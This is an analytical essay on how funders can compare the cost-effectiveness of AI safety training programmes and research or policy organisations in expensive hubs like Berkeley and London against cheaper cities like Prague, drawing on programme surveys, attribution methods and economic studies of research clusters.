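Comparing the same programme in different places would be far more informative. MATS could publish separate costs for Berkeley and London, although both are main hubs. ML4Good could provide a better comparison because it runs about a dozen bootcamps a year, of similar length and group size, in countries with very different prices. Publishing each bootcamp's cost, number of teaching assistants and number of alumni who later worked in the field would show whether the cheaper bootcamps did as well per euro. Each group has only about 20 people, so ML4Good would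 need to combine several years of results. For now, its published cost range allows only a rough estimate of the maximum saving. If the average bootcamp was typical of the more expensive countries, the cheapest saved at most 27%, well below the 40% difference between Prague and Berkeley.

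## How much of an outcome an organisation can claim

Thomas-Walters's rule amounts to counting a placement only if the person would not have got into the field anyway and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If the employer would have, the graduate has only displaced another candidate.

The displaced candidate may still do something useful elsewhere. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* says such substitutions could be a gain if they let people move to causes that suit them better, but that the job market probably isn't efficient enough to produce many of them.

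Both tests also apply to the papers in the running example. The researchers might have written the same paper at another institution, or another team might have published the result soon afterwards. In either case,

attributable share = share of outcomes that pass the entry test × share of those that also pass the replacement test.

If half of Berkeley's ten papers pass the entry test and 60% of those pass the replacement test, three papers (30%) are attributable to it, at a cost of $1.0 million each. Prague spends $1.8 million, so 1.8 of its seven papers (26%) would have to be attributable to match that cost.

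| Prague's attributable share | Attributable papers | Cost of each | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | $1.29 million | Berkeley |
| 26% | 1.8 | $1.0 million | equal |
| 30% | 2.1 | $857,000 | Prague |
| 50% | 3.5 | $514,000 | Prague |

Even if everyone in Prague worked unpaid, each attributable paper would cost $611,000 at a 20% share, which is more than it would cost at a 50% share with full pay.

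### What programmes publish

Real organisations publish almost nothing that would help a funder choose between these rows. In 2026, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, checked the public claims of 17 AI safety talent programmes. None had compared its participants with people who didn't take part, followed up its rejected applicants, or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two stated the weaknesses of their methods next to their main figure, and one gave a fully loaded cost per outcome. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' own opinions. ML4Good's later assessment is more open about its methods but also has no comparison group.

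Some evaluators do more than ask participants. To assess AI Safety Camp, Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps. It identified those who did more safety research afterwards and judged whether each would have succeeded without the Camp. An outsider's judgement is still a guess, though it is less likely than a participant's to reflect gratitude.

BlueDot Impact compared how many students worked on AI safety before and after its 2022 course. It estimated that 18 of the 342 people it accepted, or 5%, did so at the start, and then searched their online profiles for signs of safety work. The increase includes anyone who would have moved into the field without the course, and people who apply for a course on AI alignment are more likely than most to do that. BlueDot received 450 applications, so for comparison it could have searched the profiles of the 108 people it did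 not accept.

Another training organisation scores each fellow's expected career contribution before and after its programme, then multiplies the gain by the share that the programme caused. A fellow who rises from 2 to 10, with 10% of the change due to the programme, counts as (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 points. The formula separates the size of the gain from the programme's share of it, but staff and fellows supply both numbers. The organisation put its cost at about $10,000 per point, which a reader could easily mistake for the cost of a new career.

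Funders may know more about an organisation's impact than they publish. A commenter from MATS said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and kept them private.

### The MATS surveys

MATS, which publishes more data than most organisations, reported in its 2024 alumni survey that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The share attributable to MATS depends on how many respondents chose each word and what probability they meant by it. If all of the 78% chose "possibly" and meant a 25% chance, the share is about 20%. If they all chose "probably" and meant 70%, it is about 55%. This range includes the whole range in the table above and extends beyond it.

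Only 46% of alumni responded, and 78% of those were working on alignment, so the proportion among all alumni could be as low as about 36%.

Thomas-Walters was most struck by the 30% of alumni who said they would have come without a stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into the field, so MATS could be measuring its skill at choosing people more than its effect on them. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because alumni answered after they knew what the programme had done for them, and some had savings or a job to return to. Someone might also accept no pay because no other route looked as good.

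MATS collected better evidence at the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, before fellows knew how it would turn out, by asking what they would most likely be doing that winter without MATS. Alignment research was the answer for 37% (24% on their own and 13% with a mentor), while 21% expected to work at a technology company outside alignment. These answers cover only one winter, though, and someone who does alignment research alone for three months may then give up.

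MATS replied to the audit that it mainly aims to speed up careers. A funder can convert that speed-up into attributable outcomes. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate of 20% a year, a career that starts six months late loses about 11% of its value, so bringing nine or ten people forward by six months is worth about as much as adding one new researcher. At $50,000 a fellow, the equivalent of one new researcher costs about $470,000. The speed-up would be worth more if only two or three years of useful work remained before powerful AI.

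The survey suggests that few publications gained that much time. Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. The programme's largest effects may be on research organisations. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS, and a founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought MATS had accelerated its research agenda by more than a year.

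### Comparing applicants near the admission line

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. Many programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they already have much of the data this needs.

Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. The study would go as follows.

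1. The evaluators choose an outcome, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and publish that choice before they look at any results.
2. They look up every applicant on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Ideally, whoever does this doesn't know who got in.
3. They estimate how the outcome changes with the score, separately for people above and below the line.
4. They compare the two estimates at a score of 70.

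In a hypothetical programme, 60% of admitted applicants end up in the field, compared with 15% of rejected applicants. Much of that 45-point gap exists because the programme picked stronger applicants. Among applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, who are nearly alike, the figures might be 50% and 25%. The programme's effect there is 25 points, so half of its placements at the cutoff (25 ÷ 50) pass the entry test.

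Evaluators would need past applicants' consent, or another documented legal basis, because people supplied their details to apply for a place. Otherwise the work would cost little. Outside AI safety, Jabbari used a related method on applicants to LaunchCode, a coding programme. The study used weighting to make groups who had completed different amounts of the programme comparable, and found that finishing the course modestly raised employment in science and technology after four years. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded motivation, which is the main worry with AI safety fellows, and comparing applicants just above and just below the admission line handles that problem better.

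Small cohorts are the most serious practical problem. If about half of each group ends up in the field, a simple comparison of 20 admitted and 20 rejected applicants has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 44 percentage points or more. That minimum falls to 26 points with 60 people in each group, and to 13 with 240. Estimating the trend on each side of the admission cutoff requires even more people. ML4Good interviews about 40 applicants for 20 places, so 12 bootcamps would supply around 240 admitted and 240 rejected interviewees, though many would be far from the cutoff. Pooling several programmes would also help, but the result wouldn't show which of them worked.

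Noisy scores are less of a problem than they seem. If a senior researcher's rating of the same person can easily shift by a point out of ten, luck decides which side of the cutoff many people fall on, which makes the two groups more alike. It is a bigger problem when reviewers mean different things by the same score. One commenter with experience of technical hiring found after a failed recruitment round that the panel had disagreed about what a strong candidate was, which the final scores did not show.

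Some programmes also have no single cut-off between accepted and rejected applicants. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. According to MATS, language models scored those who met a minimum standard, roughly 600 then applied to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers based on the mentors' rankings. For each mentor, evaluators could compare the lowest-ranked person who received an offer with the first person on the waiting list. They would learn much less from comparing people around the 600th place, since those who only just reached that stage presumably had little chance of an offer.

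Even a large study would estimate the effect only for borderline applicants. Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that the few strongest participants matter most, and no rejected applicant resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may cause more change among borderline applicants. Neither had data. The estimate is well suited to deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but less suited to deciding whether it should exist. It also compares the programme with what rejected applicants do instead. If half of those turned away by one fellowship join another, the estimated effect can be close to zero even though both fellowships work.

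Other commenters suggested choosing by lottery among the best applicants, which would give stronger evidence. The commenter from MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when the field is short of time. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they barely apply to studying past applicants, which wouldn't affect who gets a place.

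### Who else would have got the job

An organisation can apply the entry test by following up its applicants, but only employers know who else they could have hired. Thomas-Walters found one organisation, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, that came close to addressing this. It noted that for 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer wasn't otherwise considering the candidate.

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which drew on interviews with job-seekers and hiring managers, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, and that a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. A training programme that fills such a post probably adds little. But the interviewees also described posts that stay open for months, partly because some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.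 If a graduate fills a post that would have stayed empty for another four months, the programme can claim at least those four months of work.

Displacement is more likely for junior researchers. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the worst shortages are of senior people.

In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. More research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger CV, 24 for professional connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. New skills can raise the total amount of good research, while a better CV or a reference mainly helps one candidate beat another, although it can also save an employer weeks of searching. MATS describes the survey as biased towards engaged and successful alumni.

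Programmes could find out more by asking employers, when they hire someone, what they would have done if that person hadn't applied. Programmes could then judge whether the answers were plausible from how long posts stayed vacant and how many were advertised again.

### Whether location changes the share

A newcomer in Prague has fewer offices, mentors and fellowships nearby than one in Berkeley. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes in-person work tests that last several days, which are hard to attend for people who need a visa or live far away. Hiring managers also screened for attendance at the field's events and familiarity with its vocabulary, both of which are easier for people in a hub. A programme in Prague may therefore reach people the field would otherwise have missed, which would raise the share of an outcome it can claim.

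The people most likely to apply to a programme in Prague may also be the most willing to leave. If a student would otherwise have moved to London or joined an online course, the Prague programme can claim nothing except perhaps the time it saved them. Alternatives are also becoming more common. ML4Good (2026) announced bootcamps in the UK and France for 2026 and expected to add one in East Asia. With each new programme, people outside the hubs depend a little less on any one of them to enter the field.

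No published study compares how much of an outcome organisations in different cities can claim. The nearest evidence is in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which describes a dataset Christopher Clay compiled from the profiles of 647 alumni and current fellows of nine fellowships. Of 62 Talos alumni, 20 (32%) had done another fellowship, compared with 21% at MATS. That suggests Europeans interested in policy have enough alternatives, at least once they have found the field. But the Talos sample is small, and the data leave out anyone who never entered the field.

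The replacement test depends more on where graduates work than on where they trained. In the earlier example, each placement cost $200,000 in both Berkeley and Prague. If 30% of Berkeley's placements are attributable to the programme, each attributable placement costs $667,000. Suppose two thirds of Prague's graduates would not have entered the field otherwise. If they mostly take new posts in Czechia that nobody else suitable wants, three quarters of that group might also pass the replacement test. Half of Prague's placements would then be attributable, at $400,000 each. If the same programme, with the same budget and students, sends its graduates to compete with hundreds of applicants for posts in London, perhaps three in ten of that group would pass. The attributable share would then be 20%, at $1.0 million each.

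### Several claims to one career

Programmes can easily count the same person twice. Of the 647 people in Clay's dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. If every programme claimed each of its alumni in full, together they would report at least 786 careers for 647 people. The real overlap is probably larger, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, and because local groups, career advisers and employers can also claim the same people. Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and without a formal definition. He did not say how many would have entered the field without their fellowship.

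Two organisations can still count the same outcome even if each compares what happened with what would have happened without its programme. Suppose a bootcamp and a fellowship each cost $40,000 per person, and someone needs both to become a researcher. Removing either programme would prevent the career, so each organisation can truthfully claim it and report a cost of $40,000, although the total was $80,000. If either programme alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither organisation can claim the career, even though the two programmes produced it together.

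One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It credits each programme with the average of what it adds across every order in which the programmes could have joined. In both cases, each programme gets half a career, so the claims add up to one career, which makes the method useful for totals across the field. A funder deciding whether to renew only the bootcamp should still ask what would be lost without it, assuming the fellowship continues.

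When graduates train in a cheap city and then work in a hub, organisations in both places share the credit for their work. Using the earlier figures, a ten-week fellowship costs $40,500 per person in Prague and $50,000 in Berkeley, and an organisation spends $180,000 or $300,000 a year per employee, depending on its location.

| Training | Next two years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Berkeley | $650,000 |
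| Prague | Berkeley | $640,500 |
| Prague | Prague | $400,500 |

Training someone in Prague saves only 1.5% if they then move to Berkeley, because salaries and other running costs soon exceed the cost of a short course. Someone who stays in Prague costs 38% less over the whole period, but moving is better value if they would get over 60% more done in Berkeley.

A graduate's move to a hub adds no one to the field if they would otherwise have worked on AI safety in Prague. It takes a recruit from a Czech employer, who may find it harder to fill the job than the employer in the hub would. If six of Prague's nine graduates left for London, a funder who counts only people working in Czechia would pay $600,000 for each of the three who stayed, before any discount for attribution.

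## Talent and research output outside the Bay Area and London

In the last example, sending a Prague graduate to Berkeley was better value only if they would get over 60% more done there. People in AI safety disagree about whether that happens, and mostly argue from experience. Economists have measured similar effects among inventors and mathematicians, with estimates ranging from no effect to a factor of five.

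### The argument inside the field

In a 2021 review of AI safety research for donors, the reviewer expressed a mild preference for funding projects outside the Bay Area, calling the area extremely expensive and dysfunctional. The reviewer also suspected that some funders favoured projects near them. A commenter replied that donors could check what the Bay Area adds by comparing organisations that do similar work there and in England, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or Open Philanthropy's research on the long-term future with three institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. The commenter thought enough people had worked in more than one of these places to make the comparison meaningful, even though researchers were not assigned to them at random.

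The reviewer was sceptical because there are few such organisations and the data are messy. The reviewer also argued that a donor who can read an organisation's papers learns little more from its location. Location helps predict only what nobody can observe directly, and a statistical comparison would have no data on that either. But the reviewer accepted that a pattern among known organisations might help predict how new ones will do. The commenter agreed with most of this and asked how much a new organisation's work would differ between the Bay Area and elsewhere.

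The reviewer's argument is convincing for established organisations. But a proposal from a cheap city may come from people with no track record, which leaves the funder with little evidence to judge it by. The proposed comparison wouldn't have helped much with such proposals, because it was between two expensive regions.

People replying to matthes's 2026 post described what they think people lose by leaving a hub. ElliotTep, who moved from London to Melbourne, missed deeper connections and fruitful watercooler conversations. People whose time zones are far from their colleagues' also struggle to schedule meetings and find fewer employers willing to hire them. Prague is one hour ahead of London but nine ahead of San Francisco.

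Another commenter, who moves between hubs and a city with only two other members of the movement, thought that a few conferences a year and some initiative online could provide most of the networking. This person spends about $1,100 a month more in San Francisco than in Europe, over half of it on a shared office that makes them more productive even apart from the people they meet. An office in Prague would presumably have the same effect, so the productivity gain is a weak argument for San Francisco.

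A commenter who used to agree with matthes now thinks that higher earnings in expensive cities usually make up for the rent. That is a good reason for someone who donates part of their salary to move there, but an AI safety organisation in such a city has to match the higher salaries that other employers offer.

Austin's toy model relies on a tenfold gain in impact, but the cap on how much a person can save doesn't show that the gain occurs. Results in Berkeley would have to be 1.67 times those in Prague to match Prague's cost per outcome. If moving to Berkeley gave each researcher a 7.4% chance of a tenfold gain and otherwise changed nothing, the average gain would be just enough. With a 2% chance, average results would rise by only 18%, and Prague's cost per outcome would be well below Berkeley's. A small chance of a tenfold gain could therefore justify Berkeley's costs, but Austin gave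 no evidence of how large the chance is.

### Inventors in technology clusters

The best-known measurement comes from Moretti (2019), *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, which used American patents to study the most prolific tenth of inventors between 1971 and 2007. Moretti related the number of patents each person filed in a year to the number of other inventors in the same city and field. Following the same people over time let him separate the effect of a large cluster from the tendency of gifted inventors to live in one.

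He estimated an elasticity of 0.066, meaning that a cluster 1% larger went with about 0.066% more patents per inventor. For larger differences,

output in the hub ÷ output elsewhere = (cluster size in the hub ÷ cluster size elsewhere)^elasticity.

With the elasticity rounded to 0.07, a cluster ten times larger raises output by about 17% (10^0.07 ≈ 1.17). If Berkeley's cluster is ten times larger than Prague's, Prague's researchers would produce about 8.5 papers for every ten from Berkeley's, at $211,000 each against $300,000. Berkeley's cluster would have to be about 1,500 times larger than Prague's to cancel Prague's 40% cost saving. The running example assumes lower output in Prague, at seven papers to Berkeley's ten, which would imply that Berkeley's cluster is about 160 times larger.

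Moretti's own figures for American cities lead to a similar conclusion. He calculated that if every city had the same number of computer scientists, those around San Francisco would each produce 22.5% fewer patents, while those in Memphis would each produce 23% more. This implies that a computer scientist in Memphis produces about 63% as many patents as an equally able one around San Francisco. At a cost ratio of 0.60, Memphis would still produce slightly more per dollar, despite the very large difference in cluster size.

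Moretti's case study of Rochester, New York, suggests a much larger effect. Kodak employed more than half of the city's inventors at its peak, before digital photography destroyed its business. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of inventors in Rochester fell by 49% relative to other cities. Inventors there who worked outside both Kodak and photography saw their output fall by about a fifth relative to similar inventors elsewhere. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.3 or more. At 0.3, output doubles when a cluster is ten times larger, so Prague would produce only half as much as Berkeley and would be worse value. But Rochester is a single city, and Kodak's collapse may have hurt other inventors in ways that had little to do with cluster size, for example by weakening local suppliers.

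### What the corrections change

Coefficient Giving used Moretti's paper as its main evidence on technology clusters when funding work on housing policy. It hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the paper, but he found ten problems with it. The *American Economic Review*, which published the paper in 2021, accepted Wiebe's criticism as a comment, according to the blog post *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026).

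The two most serious problems concern cause and effect. Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, showed that Moretti's test of what happens when inventors move left out the resulting change in cluster size. With that change included, Wiebe found no effect, though he noted that the data may misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect. Moretti also tried to rule out other explanations, such as local subsidies that both attract inventors and raise patenting, but his code calculated changes between different cities instead of within each city. The corrected estimate was not statistically significant.

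In the appendix to his comment, Wiebe still found a correlation between cluster size and patents per inventor, with an elasticity of 0.059, after fixing a fault that had produced a slightly different dataset each time the code ran. But he also found that citations per patent were about 0.08% lower for each 1% increase in cluster size. These two averages roughly cancel, so inventors in larger clusters may produce more patents without receiving more citations in total. One possible reason is that big firms file weak patents to use in lawsuits.

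One correction favours the hubs. In his own account, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe reported that the elasticity is much higher in large clusters than in small ones. If inventors were spread evenly across cities, the United States would then lose about three times as many patents as Moretti estimated, although the loss returns to roughly the original 11% after adjusting for quality. An average elasticity of 0.07 could therefore understate what a researcher gains by joining a cluster that is already large. Wiebe advised against changing one's mind much because of Moretti's paper.

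The table shows how the choice of elasticity affects the comparison. Prague is better value wherever its output exceeds 60% of Berkeley's.

| Elasticity | Basis | Prague's output if Berkeley's cluster is 10 times larger | If it is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No causal effect, which Wiebe's tests cannot rule out | 100% | 100% |
| 0.07 | Moretti's main estimate, rounded | 85% | 72% |
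| 0.22 | Break-even for a tenfold difference | 60% | 36% |
| 0.30 | Rough estimate from Rochester | 50% | 25% |

Using a different method, Murata and Nakajima (2026) did find a causal effect in a newer study, *Marshall meets Bartik*. They examined 9,178 moves by top inventors between American commuting zones from 1977 to 2009. Because good local research can also attract inventors, they predicted arrivals from differences in state taxes on high earners. One additional top inventor raised the output of the inventors already in the area by about 6%. Among those who shared neither an employer nor a patent with the newcomer, the gain was still 4%, which suggests that knowledge spreads between organisations in the same area.

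In an average commuting zone, where local inventors filed about 86 patents a year, a 6% gain is about five patents. This helps explain why a hub full of senior researchers might be productive, and suggests that smaller places can benefit a lot from attracting one strong person. But the study counts patents without adjusting for quality, so Wiebe's concern about weak patents may apply here too.

Patents are also an imperfect guide to AI safety, where researchers publish most of their work openly. A researcher in Prague and a researcher in Berkeley can read a new paper on the same day, but the one in Berkeley may hear earlier which experiments failed and which projects other groups are about to start.

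### Mathematicians who emigrated

Research on emigration has found much larger gaps. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) traced the careers of about 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. It counted the mathematics papers each person later published, weighted by citations, and compared medallists with equal scores, controlling for country of origin and year of competition.

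The ratios below follow from the study's estimates. The study describes migrants to the United States as four times more productive than those who stayed, meaning they produced about five times as much.

| Where the medallist worked in 2016 | Output relative to those who stayed | Output relative to migrants to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 0.53 |
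| Another country abroad | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| United States | 5.2 | 1.00 |

If a Prague organisation produced only 19% as much as one in Berkeley, no plausible saving on salaries and rent would make up the difference. Migrants to countries other than the United States and Britain are a fairer comparison for an organisation that recruits internationally. Their 61% is almost exactly the break-even point in the running example, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true figure could be above or below it. Migrants to Britain did no better than migrants to those other countries, so this study gives no reason to pay extra for London.

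Much of the gap probably has causes other than location. US universities hire people partly because they have already done good research, so productive mathematicians are more likely to move there. Equal scores at 18 don't rule this out, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that migrants may have had more talent or motivation than their scores showed.

The data on people who stayed are weaker still. The researchers could find a current job and location for only 55% of medallists, and they assumed that everyone else still lived in their country of origin. Someone who left mathematics for a bank is probably harder to trace than a professor and has few publications. If half of those counted as staying were untraced and had published nothing, the other half would have averaged twice the reported output. Migrants to the United States would then have produced 2.6 times as much as that other half,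 rather than the reported 5.2 times as much as everyone counted as staying.

The gap also combines several advantages of moving, including a better doctoral programme, research funding, strong colleagues and the chance to remain a mathematician. A funder who pays for an organisation in Prague provides some of these directly. The organisation's researchers have salaries, computing and nine colleagues, which a talented mathematician at a poorly funded university may lack. The funder therefore needs to know how much of the gap remains when both people have properly funded jobs, but the study doesn't isolate this.

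### Working together and working apart

A team can leave a hub and still share an office, in Prague for example, though people discussing cheap locations often treat leaving as working remotely. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams whose members all lived in one city with teams spread across several, using 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from around the world.

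Their main measure was whether a piece of work was disruptive, meaning that later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. About 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22% when the members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Controlling for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors narrowed the gap to 20.4% versus 19.5%, a relative loss of about 4%. For patents, the loss was about 3%.

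A 4% loss is small next to a 40% saving. Remote papers also received more citations on average in their first five years, so a funder who cares about citations might see no loss. Ten people in a Prague office are a local team by this definition, so they incur the 4% loss only on projects with people elsewhere, whereas a remote organisation with ten staff in ten cheap cities would incur it on every project.

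The division of work within teams may matter more. The researchers also had statements of each author's contribution to 89,575 papers. The same scientist helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in the same city and 51% when working remotely, while their likelihood of doing experimental work hardly changed. The drop in conceiving research was largest for junior researchers. In local teams, two authors were about equally likely to develop an idea together whether or not one was far more cited. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% for the most unequal pairs.

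A newcomer in Prague with a mentor in Berkeley may therefore spend more time running someone else's experiments and less time learning to choose a good problem. That could be a serious disadvantage in AI safety, where the choice of topic can change a project's value by far more than 4%. It is a reason for a Prague organisation to employ its own senior researchers, even though they cost more. matthes also makes an exception for people early in their careers, who benefit most from living in a hub.

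### When a few people produce most of the results

Average effects can mislead when a few people account for most of an organisation's value, and the data on mathematicians provide some evidence of this. Of the medallists who stayed at home, 0.8% were ever invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a major honour. The rate for migrants to the United States was about five percentage points higher, or over seven times as high, compared with a fivefold gap in cited papers. Migrants to Britain and other countries had no clear advantage. The benefit of the best location, or the selection of people into it, may therefore be greatest for the rarest achievements.

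Suppose the Berkeley and Prague organisations each employ ten researchers. There is a 20% chance that one of the ten in Berkeley is exceptional, and a 10% chance in Prague. All the others are ordinary. In the table, an ordinary researcher's output is 1.

| Value of an exceptional researcher | Berkeley's average output | Prague's average output | Prague's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 0.92 |
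| 100 | 29.8 | 19.9 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 209.8 | 109.9 | 0.52 |

If Prague costs 60% as much as Berkeley, it is better value unless an exceptional researcher is worth more than about 200 ordinary ones. Above that threshold Berkeley is better value, but a funder would find its advantage hard to detect from results, because in 72% of pairs of one Prague and one Berkeley organisation, neither has an exceptional researcher and the two look equally productive.

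A smaller talent pool lowers the chance of finding someone exceptional, but how much this matters depends on how unequal people's abilities are. If ability followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 candidates would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 would be 2.5 above it, a modest difference. Suppose instead that one person in 100 is at least ten times as productive as the weakest candidate, and one in 10,000 is at least 100 times as productive. The best of 1,000 would then typically be about 32 times as productive as the weakest, and the best of 100 about ten times. If Berkeley had 1,000 candidates and Prague had 100, Prague's best candidate would be less than a third as productive as Berkeley's, and a 40% discount would not make up for the difference.

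That calculation assumes that one employer can choose from the whole pool, but AI companies and other safety organisations in the Bay Area compete for the same people. If Berkeley has ten times as many candidates and ten times as many employers, each employer may have no better chance than the only one in Prague. An organisation can also recruit from outside its city, as ACS Research does. The disadvantage is therefore greatest for an organisation that hires only locally, and smallest for one that someone exceptional already wants to join. A funder who knows that such a person will lead the Prague organisation should mostly ignore the average quality of the local pool.

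### People the hubs miss

The case for looking outside the Bay Area and London is strongest where talented people have few opportunities. Economists writing for the IMF (2021) reported that Olympiad participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from high-income countries. Some of that difference reflects unused ability.

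Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed 610 more recent participants. Among those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the United States for their first degree, but only 25% did. Money was a bigger obstacle than immigration policy. Tuition or living costs were a very important reason for not applying for 57% of the developing-country group, while only about 11–15% of respondents from either richer or poorer countries said the same of the immigration climate. However, the survey asked about undergraduate study, for which most students need only a student visa. Work visas may be a larger barrier for researchers a Berkeley organisation wants to hire.

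The economists estimated that if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so, the scientific output of each group of participants would rise by 42%. They assumed moving caused the whole difference in productivity between migrants and those who stayed, so the true gain is probably smaller. Taken at face value, the estimate supports paying for people to move to a hub more than opening offices near them. An office in a cheaper place is still the better option for people who can't get a visa or won't leave their families.

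New hubs can also develop. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology attracted a quarter of the foreign participants in the sample, partly by recruiting them and offering funding. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that other places could copy this with open borders, full scholarships and a strong university. They also mention Brazil's Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada, a public institute that draws mathematicians from across South America. A cheap city could do the same, but the scholarships would use up part of the saving.

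Distance from the hubs may also help people to think independently. matthes thinks that groupthink is more common in the biggest hubs, though the evidence is anecdotal, and the 2021 reviewer disliked having so much of the field in one place. Suppose a Berkeley group has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a popular safety method. A second Berkeley group that shares all its assumptions adds nothing, because it notices the flaw only when the first does. A less productive Prague group with an independent 30% chance of noticing it raises the chance that at least one group does to 65%, so it is worth more than the second Berkeley group. But people in Prague read the same forums and often apply to the same funders, so they may still share many of the hubs' assumptions.

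Nuño Sempere was in Paraguay when he started Sentinel, which monitors emerging global risks. He paid for its early work with consulting profits and raised outside funding later. Low costs let him take what he called "illegible bets", projects whose value is hard to demonstrate to others. He thinks distance may have reduced his funding, although he felt evaluated rather than welcome when he visited the United States. His experience suggests that a cheap location is most useful before a project has anything to show a funder, and that distance becomes a greater disadvantage once the project needs to raise money.

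## Policy organisations in Brussels and Asian capitals

Policy organisations need access to the officials who make decisions, few of whom work in Berkeley. EU officials are in Brussels, and Japanese, Singaporean and Chinese officials are in Tokyo, Singapore and Beijing. A Bay Area office can therefore be a handicap for policy work, because its staff pay high rents and still have to fly to meetings. A London office is at least near the UK government.

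A team in a cheap city can also be too far from policymakers, even within the right region. Czechia belongs to the EU, but a policy team in Prague is a flight away from most of the people who write EU law. In the running example, the Prague team achieved one policy change a year and the Berkeley team two, and each change cost more in Prague. Moving the Prague team to Brussels might improve that result more than any saving on rent would.

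### Putting a price on a probability

Many groups push for each policy change, so a funder has to think in probabilities:

expected value per dollar = change in the probability of a decision × value of the decision ÷ cost.

The change in probability is the chance of the decision with the organisation minus the chance without it, so it already accounts for attribution. The value is how much better off the world is if the government takes the decision.

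Suppose a Brussels team spends $1 million and a Washington team spends $3 million, and each raises the chance that its government adopts a safety rule from 30% to 32%. Dividing the cost by 0.02 gives $50 million per expected rule in Brussels and $150 million in Washington. The Washington team is better value only if an American rule is worth more than three times as much as a European one.

That multiple depends on both teams having the same effect. In the table, the Brussels team still adds two points, while the Washington team's effect varies.

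| Points added by the Washington team | Cost per expected rule | How many times as valuable the US rule must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $600 million | 12 |
| 1 | $300 million | 6 |
| 2 | $150 million | 3 |
| 4 | $75 million | 1.5 |
| 6 | $50 million | 1 |

The same calculation applies within Europe. A team working on EU rules from Prague for $600,000 a year would have to add more than 1.2 points to beat the Brussels team on cost per outcome.

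Nobody can observe a rise of two percentage points in the chance that a government adopts a rule, because the government either adopts it or doesn't. Even over 100 similar decisions, a funder would expect only 32 successes instead of 30. The effect can also be negative. When CeSIA in Paris raised money for its first year, it listed polarising the debate between AI ethics and AI safety among the ways its work could go wrong. A team with an 80% chance of adding three points and a 20% chance of subtracting two still adds two on average, but its funder may end up paying for work that does harm.

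### Is an American rule worth three European ones?

The case for Brussels starts with the EU's AI Act, which sets binding rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, argues that the Code matters because it is linked to enforceable law, unlike voluntary schemes such as the G7's Hiroshima process. Developers can show compliance in other ways, but they may then face closer scrutiny. OpenAI and the French company Mistral have signed the Code.

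The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can demand documents, have models evaluated and impose corrections. As a last resort, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

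European rules may also change what companies do elsewhere. Talos Network argues that the AI Act and its codes already influence laws in some US states and other countries, and that leading developers are adjusting their internal processes to European standards. Talos was raising money for European placements, so it had a financial interest in this claim. interface says only that the Code could have an effect beyond Brussels.

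The case for Washington is that many leading developers are American, and most of the others are Chinese. The US government has direct authority over American companies' laboratories and staff, including their work on models they never sell in Europe. A company that dislikes an EU rule can delay a European release or offer Europeans a different version, which may leave the riskiest work unchanged.

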